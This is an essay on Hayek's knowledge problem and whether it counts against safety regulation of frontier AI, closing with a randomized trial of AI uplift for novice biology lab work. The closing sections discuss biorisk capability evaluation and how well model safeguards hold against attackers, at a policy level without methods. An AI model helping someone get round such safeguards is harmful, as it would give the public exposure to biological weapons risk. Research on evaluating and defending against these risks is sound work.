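# Hayek's knowledge problem and the regulation of frontier AI

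## What did Hayek mean by the knowledge problem?

The knowledge problem is the claim that no single person or authority can ever have all the knowledge needed to direct an economy. Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), a Vienna-born economist who taught in London, Chicago and Freiburg and won a Nobel prize in 1974, developed it as an argument against socialist central planning. Free-market writers now use it against government rules for the most advanced AI models, arguing that officials would have to guess which of a model's abilities are dangerous. Their opponents answer that only a few firms build such models, so a regulator at least knows which firms to examine. Hayek's claim was more specific than the slogan that governments do not know enough, and how well it supports either side depends on those specifics.

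The claim grew out of a debate about socialism. In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of factories, machines and land, there could be no genuine market prices for them, and so a planner could not use them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a well-informed planning board could. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson 2024) summarizes Lange's position as the view that a board that knew people's preferences and the available resources could solve for the prices. Hayek's best-known answer was an essay published in 1945.

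### The argument of 1945

Hayek (1945) begins *The Use of Knowledge in Society* by granting the planners' assumption that somebody has all the relevant information, a settled system of preferences and a complete list of means. Finding the best use of resources would then be a matter of pure logic. Economists had already worked out that, in the best solution, the rate at which one good can replace another at the margin must be the same in every use. If a ton of steel can replace two tons of timber in ships but only one in houses, then moving a ton of steel from houses to ships frees two tons of timber, of which the houses need only one. The spare ton can make somebody better off without making anybody worse off, so the first arrangement cannot have been the best.

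Hayek objects that no society is ever in this position, because the "data" are never given to a single mind. They exist as incomplete and often contradictory bits of knowledge in the heads of separate people, so a planner who begins from the data has skipped the hard part. Anyone who runs a shop plans, so the dispute is about whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many people should each plan for themselves. Hayek proposes to settle it by asking which arrangement makes fuller use of the knowledge people already have.

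For Hayek, whether experts are best placed to hold knowledge depends on what kind it is. He concedes that a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position to have the best scientific knowledge available, by which he means knowledge of general rules. But he immediately adds that relying on experts only moves the difficulty to selecting them, because whoever selects them must be able to tell who knows best. He sets this problem aside by assuming it is solved, and argues that scientific knowledge is a small part of the knowledge an economy uses.

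The larger part is what Hayek calls "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Somebody knows that a machine stands idle half the week, that a colleague's skill is going to waste, or that surplus stock could keep a factory running when deliveries stop. A shipper earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent by knowing which opportunities are open this month. Nobody can derive such facts from theory, and many of them soon go out of date. The people who know them have an advantage over any expert, and society can benefit from it only if they make the decisions themselves or actively cooperate in making them. Cooperation allows somebody else to decide, provided that the person with the knowledge willingly takes part.

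This kind of knowledge matters so much because circumstances change. Hayek writes that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", and that if everything went as expected, a single plan would serve for years. He thinks economists underrate change because they look at totals, which move far less than the details beneath them. The totals hold steady because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Even a large mechanised plant keeps running only because its managers can buy roof tiles, stationery and a thousand other things at short notice.

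A central office, though, works from statistics. To compile them, statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place, quality and other respects, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. A report of forty idle lorries in a district does not show which of them can carry milk. Hayek concludes that a planner who relies on statistics cannot take direct account of such circumstances, and must find some way to leave the decisions that depend on them to the "man on the spot". Sending all the facts to a board that processes them and then issues orders will not work, because the facts will have changed by the time the orders are issued.

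### Tin, and what a price leaves out

The man on the spot knows his own surroundings well but the rest of the world hardly at all, even though almost anything that happens elsewhere might affect what he should do. Hayek argues that he can manage with very little knowledge of these events, and uses tin as an example.

Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply fails. A few firms know of it directly. They bid for the available tin or look for other sources, and the price rises. A manufacturer of cans on another continent knows only that tin costs more, so he uses less of it or switches to a substitute. The substitute becomes scarcer and its price rises too, so its other users also economise or look for substitutes. In the end tens of thousands of people use tin and its substitutes more sparingly, though nobody has ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know what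 happened.

The can manufacturer never learns whether a mine closed or an inventor found a new alloy, and he doesn't need to. He needs to know how much harder tin has become to get compared with the other things he might use, and the price gives him that in a single number. Hayek compares him to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* points out that a price both conveys scarcity and gives people a reason to act on it. A ministry circular announcing a tin shortage would inform manufacturers without giving them that reason.

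Hayek does not claim that the price system works perfectly, and says that it conveys knowledge less well as prices grow more rigid. A more serious limit is that prices cover what people buy and sell, and much important knowledge is never reflected in them. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, applies Hayek's 1945 essay to software firms and finds that knowledge is scattered there too, but without prices to combine it. For example, a developer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, while a manager knows who those users are and how they might be harmed, and no price brings the two facts together. Showing that knowledge is scattered is therefore not enough to show that a market will combine it.

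### Discovery and prediction

In the 1945 essay, most of the knowledge in question is already known to someone. Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture at Kiel, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), which describes competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used". It would be absurd to hold a race if everyone knew the winner, and competition between firms is likewise worth its considerable cost only because nobody can predict the result. Economists who start with a given quantity of scarce goods are assuming part of what competition has to find out, namely which things are goods and which are scarce.

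Hayek admits that his theory of competition cannot be tested in the cases that make it interesting. To measure how well competition discovers facts, an observer would need to know those facts already, and competition would then be unnecessary. He relies instead on the broad historical observation that societies that use competition have discovered more than societies that do not. This is some evidence for the theory, but it could not settle a dispute about one industry. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that if the consequences of innovation are inherently unpredictable, rapid innovation by firms does not prove that the public gains, because competition can lead to unforeseen harms as well as unforeseen benefits.

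Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), deals with what an outside observer can predict. It uses the mathematician Warren Weaver's distinction between two kinds of complexity. In "unorganized complexity", such as the molecules of a gas, an observer can make predictions from averages and frequencies, without facts about each element. In "organized complexity", which includes markets and much of biology, the result also depends on how the particular elements connect with one another, so averages are not enough. Hayek thinks we can often make only "pattern predictions" about such systems, which describe the general character of what will happen but not the individual events.

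The lecture uses the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. An observer who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. He cannot find these things out, so he cannot predict the result, but he can soon tell which game the players are playing and what sort of moves to expect and not to expect. Predictions of this kind have content, since events could prove them false. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of Hayek's method, adds that the theory of a complex system may itself be underspecified, so that even a complete set of facts would not yield a full explanation.

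In the lecture, Hayek warns against treating something as important because it happens to be measurable. He prefers "true but imperfect knowledge" to a pretence of exactness, and ends by advising policymakers to work like gardeners, who provide the conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape every part. He was advising them on how to act with limited knowledge, not telling them to do nothing, and he did accept some rules on safety.

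### Scattered, tacit, or not yet there

Hayek makes three different claims in these texts, and people who cite him often conflate them. The first is that knowledge is scattered. Somebody knows each fact, but no one person knows them all. The second is that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it fully into words. The third is that some knowledge does not exist yet, because people create it only by trying things.

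Even careful summaries mix local knowledge with tacit knowledge. Gogoll describes knowledge of time and place as local, situational and "often tacit". *Austrian Economics and Knowledge* (Bylund 2026) distinguishes the senses of "knowledge" used by economists of Hayek's school. In it, Bylund reads the 1945 passage on statistics as being about tacit knowledge, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. But the word "tacit" does not occur in Hayek's essay, and he says there that statistics fail because they lump unlike things together. The owner of an idle machine could easily describe it over the telephone. Such facts are hard to collect because there are millions of them and they go out of date.

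Hayek adopted the term "tacit knowledge" later, in his writings of the 1960s, according to *Hayek on tacit knowledge* (Oguz, 2010). He took it from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi but did not accept everything it implied. In the Kiel lecture he describes, without using the term, skills that people could not recite in detail or report to a government agency. Polanyi held a more radical view, according to *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy* (2024). He thought that all knowing has a tacit and personal side, and so refused to sort knowledge into separate types. If Polanyi was right, Hayek's concession about experts needs care, because their science would also rest partly on know-how that they could not write down for an official.

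Knowledge that does not exist yet poses a different difficulty. *AI won't fix central planning*, from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, gives the example of the Sony Walkman. Before the 1979 launch, Sony's surveys repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. No survey could have found the demand, because people came to want the Walkman partly because it was in front of them. Bylund would call this uncertainty rather than a knowledge problem, since no one can know what consumers will value when a producer has to act. On that account, entrepreneurs profit from bearing uncertainty, not from knowing more than other people. The article also suggests that economists of this school may have exaggerated how much knowledge problems explain.

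The distinction matters because each difficulty has a different remedy. An authority can collect scattered knowledge by getting people to report it, if they are willing and the reports arrive in time. To use tacit knowledge, the authority has to watch or hire the people who have it, or leave the decision to them. If the knowledge does not exist yet, somebody has to run an experiment to produce it.

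### Why a bigger computer is not enough

Lange thought that computers had made the argument obsolete. In the 1960s he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and suggested that an electronic computer could solve the planner's equations in under half a second. Hayek agreed in his Nobel lecture that once somebody has the facts, modern computers should make it easy to put them into the formulas and derive a prediction. He said the difficulty is finding the facts, and that science can do little to help with this.

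Each of the three claims describes missing knowledge that computing power alone does not supply. A computer can combine scattered facts faster than a planning board could, but only facts that a person or instrument has recorded and sent. It cannot calculate with know-how that has never been recorded as data, or collect knowledge that does not exist. *Friedrich Hayek*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts this last point in its strongest form: there is no truth about what a price should be apart from the process in which sellers learn what buyers will pay and buyers decide what they want. Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who doubts that, if asked without context, anyone could say what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. People find out when they are standing in an airport next to a free drinking fountain, or have just walked five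 miles in the heat.

Davidson concludes that AI does not change the knowledge problem. Part of the argument relies on a 2023 finding that language models could not generalise beyond their training data, which is weak evidence now that models have advanced so far. The point about the sparkling water does not depend on that finding.

The most developed dissent comes from the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They argue that AI turns tacit and local knowledge into something that can travel. Hayek's shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which stock was in surplus or which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, and they think that machine learning systems at Walmart's headquarters, drawing on detailed sales data from its tills, can now reverse that advantage. Their model has a headquarters and a number of local managers, say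 of cafés. As long as a manager's local knowledge cannot leave her, output is higher if she owns the café, because she then keeps more of what her learning earns and so has more reason to learn. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and central ownership is sure to do better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

N is the number of managers, who are assumed to be alike, and K is the number of cafés whose affairs headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which central coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of that return, before any gain from coordination, that she could get on her own. With ten cafés and α at one half, coordination has to multiply returns about eightfold for the condition to hold if headquarters can process two cafés, but only by about 1.6 if it can process all ten.

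Computing power, K in the model, matters a great deal once local knowledge has become transferable, but raising it changes nothing while that knowledge stays with the manager. To that extent, even the dissenters agree that a bigger computer is not enough. They dispute how long any knowledge will remain local, and they have a strong case on tacit knowledge. Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, yet, as the Cosmos Institute concedes, there are now very capable self-driving cars. To build them, engineers needed recordings of driving rather than explanations from drivers.

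The case is weaker for knowledge that does not exist yet. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to patterns that only machines could find, such as protein structures, but this is scientific knowledge, which Hayek already accepted that a central body might command. They also accept that local decisions may keep an advantage during turbulence and innovation, and that AI may do badly on rare cases with little data. In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that AI favours centralization. He argues that much tacit knowledge about marketing or managing supplies sits at headquarters, and that AI could just as well give it to a café owner, who would then no longer need to belong to a chain. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of one firm. That seems fair, since Walmart plans inside a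 market and can use the prices there.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a firm that trains such models. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developers of other models keep the parameters and let people use the models through a service. A capability evaluation is a test meant to find out what a model can do, for instance by giving it programming or laboratory problems and scoring the answers. Regulators care most about evaluations for dangerous capabilities, which are those that could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

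## How is the argument turned against AI regulation, and would Hayek have agreed?

Hayek wrote against boards that would run a whole economy. A law that makes a frontier developer test its models for dangerous capabilities is much narrower, since the developer still decides what to build, whom to hire and what to charge. Critics who cite Hayek against such laws therefore have to show that the knowledge problem applies to regulators as well as planners.

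Three American writers supply most of their case. Jeffrey Depp is a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group in Washington. Gregory Dickinson teaches law at the University of Nebraska. Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and has argued for freer innovation for 34 years. Put together, and at its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. A rule about frontier models will do more good than harm only if its authors have a fair idea which capabilities are dangerous, which precautions would reduce the danger, and what people would lose by the restriction.
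2. This knowledge lies scattered among developers, customers and users. Some of it is tacit, and some will not exist until people have used the models.
3. Officials who write the rule in advance therefore have to guess.
4. A wrong guess is hard to correct once it is law. Legislatures amend statutes slowly, no official loses money when a rule misfires, and the rule itself stops people from trying the things that would have exposed the mistake.
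5. Customers, competitors and courts react to trouble when it appears, and they change course faster than a legislature.

The argument's conclusion is that governments should leave frontier models to competition and the law that already applies to everybody, instead of writing special rules for them in advance.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook, but without it the argument shows that regulators, like everyone else, will make mistakes, and gives no reason to prefer the alternative.

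Depp's main argument in *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* (2026) is that AI develops through experiment and that its capabilities, uses and even dangers are "often unknown until they emerge through use". *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, another 2026 essay, adds that better data and forecasting would not remove this uncertainty, because it is part of innovation. Few experts foresaw what people would do with the internet or smartphones. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, treat leaving AI to the market as only one possible answer, but they are also pessimistic about forecasting. They note that forecasters kept predicting for over a decade that solar power would level off or shrink, while it grew by roughly 25% a year. They expect AI to be unusually hard to regulate well.

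Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that to write good rules for self-driving cars, lawmakers would need to know how well cameras, radar and laser sensors work, how people in different towns actually drive, how much risk each person will accept, and what the local roads and weather are like. They cannot collect all this information, so they legislate on a guess, and restrictions "ossify guesses into rules and punish deviation". American agencies then have to go through so many procedural steps to revise a rule that they tend to avoid revising it, and the old rule stays in force after the technology it was meant for is obsolete.

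The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* argues more bluntly that nobody knows what AI will be useful for or what will go wrong with it, so bureaucrats cannot know either. The libertarian magazine Reason similarly asked why politicians should see the way forward when the best technologists are struggling to. This argument is weaker than it seems, because if nobody knows, developers and their customers don't know either, and the regulator is no worse placed than they are. Hayek's argument depends on knowledge that somebody already has, or will discover if left free to look.

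Depp and Dickinson also argue that large firms capture their regulators. In September 2025, Thierer warned Congress against European-style rules and quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". These arguments concern incentives and compliance costs, and they would hold even if regulators knew everything. Dickinson does link capture to the knowledge problem, arguing that officials who lack expertise have to ask for it, and that the firms best able to supply it have reasons to recommend rules that suit themselves.

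### From the planner to the regulator

Israel Kirzner, an economist of Hayek's school at New York University, made the connection between planning and regulation in *The Perils of Regulation* (1978). In a short version of the argument, *Competition, Regulation, and the Market Process* (1982), he argues that markets contain a way of finding mistakes, without assuming that they get prices and products right. Suppose a dealer sells a machine part for $8 because she does not know that buyers across town will pay $12. Anyone who notices the difference can profit by buying at $8 and selling at $12, which pushes the two prices together. These traders correct the dealer's mistake without needing a theory of the market.

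Kirzner then imagines selfless officials who want only what consumers want. They may decide that milk is too expensive or that too many unsafe toys are on sale, but they have nothing like the profit motive to help them discover their own mistakes. Worse, in Kirzner's view, their orders may block something that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to screen users' requests with a separate filter. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data might be cheaper and safer, but firms that must buy the filter anyway have less reason to find this out. Nobody notices the loss, because it causes no shortage or surplus.

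Kirzner (1984) argues in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* that research would not remove the knowledge problem, because people cannot search for knowledge they do not know they lack. He gives the example of a man who hunts for a colleague's telephone number without realising that the colleague is in the same room, or is the wrong person to ask. Kirzner applies this argument to "piecemeal" intervention in a free market as well as to full planning. He allows that a deliberate search may find knowledge that lies within a small area or organisation.

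This does extend Hayek's argument, but it does not make a regulator into a planner. A planner who abolishes markets also loses the prices, whereas a regulator works among firms that still buy, sell and compete, so prices reflect at least part of what a rule costs them. Kirzner's correcting mechanism also works only on mistakes that somebody can profit from correcting. If a firm sells a product that endangers strangers, the danger creates no price gap for a trader to profit from closing.

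Leonid Hurwicz, who had attended Hayek's classes in London and later shared a Nobel prize, made a similar objection in a comment printed with Kirzner's 1984 paper. Economists can prove that competitive prices are efficient only if they assume, among other things, that there are no externalities (effects on people outside the transaction, such as pollution). Where externalities exist, Hurwicz knew of no basis for claiming that a free market would give the best result. Kirzner did not rely on those proofs, but he did rely on profit to lead people to discover errors, and profit does not lead them to discover the errors that externalities cause.

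Hurwicz also distinguished two kinds of government action. Governments set "rules of the game", for instance by creating patents, and they sometimes decide the outputs, inputs or prices of particular goods, which he called "micro-targeting". He shared Kirzner's doubts about micro-targeting by a large modern state. But he thought Kirzner's paper deserved the Scottish verdict of "not proven" on the general merits of markets against intervention.

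### What would take the regulator's place

Depp relies on users, business customers, reputation and competition to discipline developers. A developer whose models are unreliable or unsafe loses customers to one that does better, and Depp expects this to happen faster than any agency could act. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* adds the signals people get from prices and one another. A bank choosing an AI service, for example, can test it on its own work, and will probably drop a service that leaks its clients' details. The bank uses knowledge of its own business that no ministry has. This is a sensible mechanism for reliability and privacy, and it will often work better than a rulebook.

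Thierer's alternative is to make permissionless innovation the default. The R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom* defines this as letting people create things without asking for approval first. Thierer contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. According to Winter and Bullock, he would have government enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law", which means standards and guidance without legal force.

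But the default has an exception. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a 2017 paper by Thierer and co-authors, would let innovation continue "unless a compelling case can be made" that it will bring serious harm to society. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* gives the exception as a concrete, near-term threat, and pairs it with targeted laws for specific abuses. A safety advocate could accept this wording and argue that frontier models fall under the exception.

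Dickinson's main alternative is the common law, the body of rules on injury, contract and fraud that judges have built up case by case. A court hears each dispute after the harm has happened, so it does not have to forecast what a technology will do. Both sides have good reason to bring forward the facts, and the court applies principles older than the technology. This can work even when the software is obscure. In 2013 a federal court in California let claims against Toyota over sudden acceleration go ahead, although the plaintiffs' expert could not say for certain which software bug was to blame. Dickinson thinks courts could deal with AI systems in the same way.

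This method uses scattered knowledge well, and Hayek would have approved of that. But it works only after harm has happened, and only if a victim can sue and trace the damage to a defendant.

### What Hayek allowed

Hayek discussed safety rules in *Individualism and Collectivism*, the third chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), a year before his essay on knowledge. He rejects controls on prices and quantities because people can then no longer learn about changes in circumstances from prices. He treats restrictions on methods of production differently. Forbidding "certain poisonous substances", or requiring special precautions in their use, is "fully compatible with the preservation of competition". He says the same of limits on working hours and certain sanitary requirements.

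Hayek attaches three conditions. The restriction must affect all potential producers equally, nobody may use it to control prices or quantities indirectly, and its advantages must exceed its social costs. He accepts that such rules make production more expensive but says they may still be well worth it.

Later in the chapter, Hayek discusses harms that prices do not reflect. Competition and private property work well when an owner gains from all the useful services of the property and suffers for all the damage it does to others. Hayek says that in some fields "no legal arrangements" can create this condition. His examples include deforestation, some methods of farming, and the smoke and noise of factories. In such cases, he writes, "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism", and he names direct regulation by authority as that substitute. He adds that this is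 no reason to suppress competition where it can work.

So Hayek did not think that the knowledge problem ruled out safety regulation. Stricter free-marketeers have criticized him for this. In *Hayek's Road to Serfdom* (1996), Block calls Hayek "lukewarm, at best" in his support of laissez-faire capitalism and lists the passages from this chapter among Hayek's "concessions to socialism".

Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, reads the book the other way. Hayek's target in 1944 was central planning, but Makovi argues that his ideas about prices and the rule of law also count against "command-and-control" regulation, which Makovi calls a "light" form of command socialism. On this view, every intervention makes a decision for people that they could have made using their own knowledge. That is a fair account of what Hayek feared, but he also expressly allowed some interventions. The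 two readings are compatible if Hayek objected mainly to officials telling particular firms how to run their business, and much less to prohibitions that apply to everybody.

His later work supports this. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), in a passage that Dickinson quotes, Hayek says that rules should apply to "an unknown and indeterminable number of persons and instances". Someone who commands a particular person to do a particular thing must know that person's circumstances, whereas a general rule prohibits certain actions for everyone, and each person fits their own plans around it.

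Dickinson infers that lawmakers should seldom write laws for a particular technology. But a ban on "certain poisonous substances" is about particular substances, so the generality Hayek wanted must concern the people under the rule more than its subject. A ban on releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent would meet that standard if it bound everyone who trains models. A licence that officials grant to firms they approve of would probably fail, because Hayek also wanted every trade to be open to all on equal terms. A rule that is worded generally but in practice applies to five companies is a harder case, because the number of persons it covers is hardly unknown and officials could write it with those five in mind.

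### How much knowledge a prohibition takes

In the opening of *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, carried by the International Center for Law & Economics, Depp argues that government cannot regulate AI effectively because neither federal nor state regulators have the knowledge to "determine what AI should become". They surely don't, and Hayek would have agreed. But that is a question for a planner, and a safety regulator can do a good deal without answering it. Depp's immediate target is an executive order by President Trump that asks agencies for voluntary frameworks and reporting standards, among other things. Officials can ask for reports without knowing what AI should become, and reports are one of the ways they learn.

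Paint is an easier case to think about. To direct the paint industry, a ministry would have to know how much paint of each colour every town wants, which factories have spare vats, and what to do when a pigment runs short. To ban lead in house paint, it has to know that lead poisons children, that they swallow it in flakes and dust, and that painters can manage without it at an affordable cost. These are general facts of the kind Hayek thought experts might know, and they will still be true next year. The ministry doesn't need to know what will replace the lead, because the manufacturers will work that out.

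Dickinson's example of alcohol shows the same difference. After at least a century of study, researchers still disagree about the health effects of moderate drinking. A draft federal report of January 2025 linked one drink a day to a higher risk of liver cirrhosis and various cancers, while a review by the National Academies found that moderate drinkers had more breast cancer but lower overall mortality. Dickinson asks what hope lawmakers have of writing wise laws about generative AI if they cannot settle this question. A legislature would fail if it tried to set the right amount of alcohol for everyone, but it can ban drunk driving without settling the medical question, because it needs to know only that drinking makes drivers dangerous to other people.

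The researchers' disagreement is also over a scientific question, and no publican or drinker knows the missing fact. The usual reason for leaving the choice to drinkers is that they bear most of the risk and differ in how much they mind it, but that reason weakens when other people bear the risk.

A prohibition also calls for a comparison, where a plan calls for the best of all possible arrangements. Let p be the yearly chance of some disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the fraction by which a rule would cut the chance, and C the yearly cost of the rule, including what people lose by it. The rule is worth having, on average, when

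p > C / (r × L).

Suppose the rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It is worth having if the chance without it is above 0.2% a year. An official who cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 5% knows enough to act. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 0.2%, the formula cannot show whether the rule is worth having until somebody learns more.

Forbidding a severe harm thus takes much less knowledge than directing production, but it still takes some, and that knowledge is harder to get for frontier models than for paint. Once a chemist has shown that a pigment contains lead, the finding applies to every house painted with it. A test result for a model may not hold for long, because the model may do new things when users find a better way to prompt it or connect it to other software. The official also needs to estimate r, which depends on whether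 the rule covers the right models and whether the precaution works.

### Risks that fall on strangers

In Hayek's example, news of a tin shortage spreads because the people who want tin bid for it. A price could reflect the risk of an epidemic in the same way only if the people at risk could bid. Suppose a drug company pays for a model that is good at planning laboratory work, and the same ability could help someone else make a dangerous virus. The drug company and the developer both gain. Most of the people the virus might kill are customers of neither, so they have no purchase to withhold, and the risk to them does not affect the price of the service. If a more careful developer removes the ability, the drug company may go elsewhere, in which case competition rewards the less careful developer.

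Reputation works rather better, since few businesses would want to buy from a developer whose model had helped kill people. But it takes effect only after the deaths, and only if somebody traces them to the model, so it deters a firm beforehand only as far as the firm expects to be caught. A ruined reputation also cannot cost the owners more than the firm is worth, however many people die.

Some economists who admire markets accept this objection. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* is by a Chicago-trained economist who wrote a free-market textbook and has come to think that markets are probably leading people towards an uncontrollable superintelligence. The essay argues that anyone who believes smarter-than-human AI would be a significant threat to human survival should doubt that markets will handle it, however much they trust markets elsewhere. The objection also applies to any other serious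 harm that the developer and its customers do not pay for.

Depp's "millions of users making choices" will reveal a great deal about what users want. But harm to non-users resembles the case Hayek described in 1944, in which the damage "cannot be effectively charged to the owner".

### What the critics can answer

The critics are less absolute than some of their titles. In the second essay, Depp does not propose a "regulatory vacuum" but asks for "institutional humility". Dickinson wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general", which leaves room for some. Both could accept everything Hayek allowed and still oppose most of the AI laws that legislatures have passed. The laws Dickinson criticises in discussing the knowledge problem deal with deepfakes, manipulative web design, biased hiring software and data sharing. In these areas lawmakers do have to weigh many people's tastes against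 one another, and the knowledge problem is at its strongest.

On dangerous capabilities, the critics can point to Hayek's third condition. He wrote that "the only question" is whether the advantages of a restriction exceed its social costs, and he did not presume that they do. The International Center for Law & Economics, in comments on AI regulation, asks for the same test and adds that regulation should correct "demonstrated market failures". It also wants future AI rules to be reviewed regularly and to expire unless renewed. Requiring a demonstrated failure is stricter than Hayek's test, because a disaster that has not happened yet is difficult to demonstrate. The knowledge problem alone does not settle how a government should act before it has such proof.

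The critics can also say that everyone will underestimate the harm a rule does, since nobody can count the discoveries it prevents. Hayek gives them some support in the next chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*. He grants that forcing everyone in Britain to use the same kind of car might make cars cheaper, and that compulsory standards might bring other gains, but he would usually forgo them because "we ought to leave room for the unforeseeable free growth". That passage, however, is about compelling people in order to secure an advantage. Hayek was readier to accept the drawbacks of rules on poisons and smoke, where the concern was damage to people's health and to their neighbours.

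Block instead objects that arguments from external effects have no stopping point. Window boxes, soap and smiles also affect other people, he argues, so a government that may act on such effects may act on anything. Hayek does have a stopping point, though a vague one. He would look for a substitute for prices when the gap between private and social costs "becomes important", and he would still weigh the costs of the remedy. That standard leaves much more room for argument about deepfakes than about a model that could help to start an epidemic.

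Another reply is that the law already forbids the harm. The Adam Smith Institute accepts "general and necessary rules" against killing and poisoning people, and says we cannot go further. But murder by poison was already a crime in 1944, and Hayek still thought a government might ban some poisons and require precautions with others.

The critics' best answer relies on the word "certain", because Hayek was writing about substances that chemists and doctors had already identified as poisonous. An official could look up arsenic in a reference book, and two laboratories would agree on whether a sample contained it. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models, and specialists disagree about how much a given capability adds to the danger. Hayek's exception covers dangers that people have already identified, and is harder to apply to those that officials only suspect. If this is right, the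 dispute is less about Hayek's principles than about the facts a regulator would need to find out about a model and whether anybody knows them.

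## What would a regulator have to know, and who knows it?

Whether a model is dangerous depends on several separate facts, some of which are not about the model, so no laboratory can test it for danger the way a chemist tests paint for lead.

To regulate a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, an official needs to know what it can do for a person who prompts it skilfully and connects it to suitable software. She also needs to know its uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. A model that recites a virology textbook adds little for anyone who owns the textbook. She needs to know how well the developer's safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, work against people who try to get round them. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what defences they would meet, from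 the firms that check orders for synthetic DNA to the makers of vaccines. Finally, she needs to know how much useful work a restriction would stop.

A regulator needs these answers to estimate the variables in the earlier comparison of a rule's costs and benefits. Capability, uplift and the number of likely attackers determine the yearly chance of a disaster (p), and defences affect both that chance and the size of the loss (L). If the rule requires safeguards, their strength determines how much the rule reduces that chance (r). The useful work the rule stops is a large part of its cost (C).

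| What the regulator needs to know | What kind of knowledge it is | Who is best placed to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do when well prompted and equipped | Scientific once somebody has tested for it; until then, often not known to anyone | The developer, which has the unrestricted model, with specialists in the field |
| How much uplift it gives | Scientific in kind, but mostly not yet known, because finding out takes trials with people | Researchers who can run controlled trials |
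| How well the safeguards hold | Partly scientific (how a filter does under attack), partly time and place (where the filter is running this week) | The developer's own staff, and outsiders who try to break in |
| Who would misuse it | Time and place, and the people concerned hide it | Intelligence agencies and police; developers see some of it in their users' accounts |
| What defences exist | Mostly time and place, scattered among many organisations | DNA suppliers, laboratories, health agencies |
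| What useful work a restriction would stop | Time and place for today's work; not yet known for future discoveries | The scientists and other users whose work it stops |

Biology is a good case to work through. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that every safety framework frontier developers had published by July 2025 mentioned it. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots, and Anthropic develops the Claude models.) Anthropic is concerned because a virus can spread far beyond an attacker's targets, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the practical obstacles to making one.

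### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people recruited around Boston who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates. In the trial, 77 participants could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. They worked without a teacher in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

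The participants had five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The instructions gave goals but no methods, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety filters. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

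The main measure was how many people completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

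The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given how rarely the internet group succeeded, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

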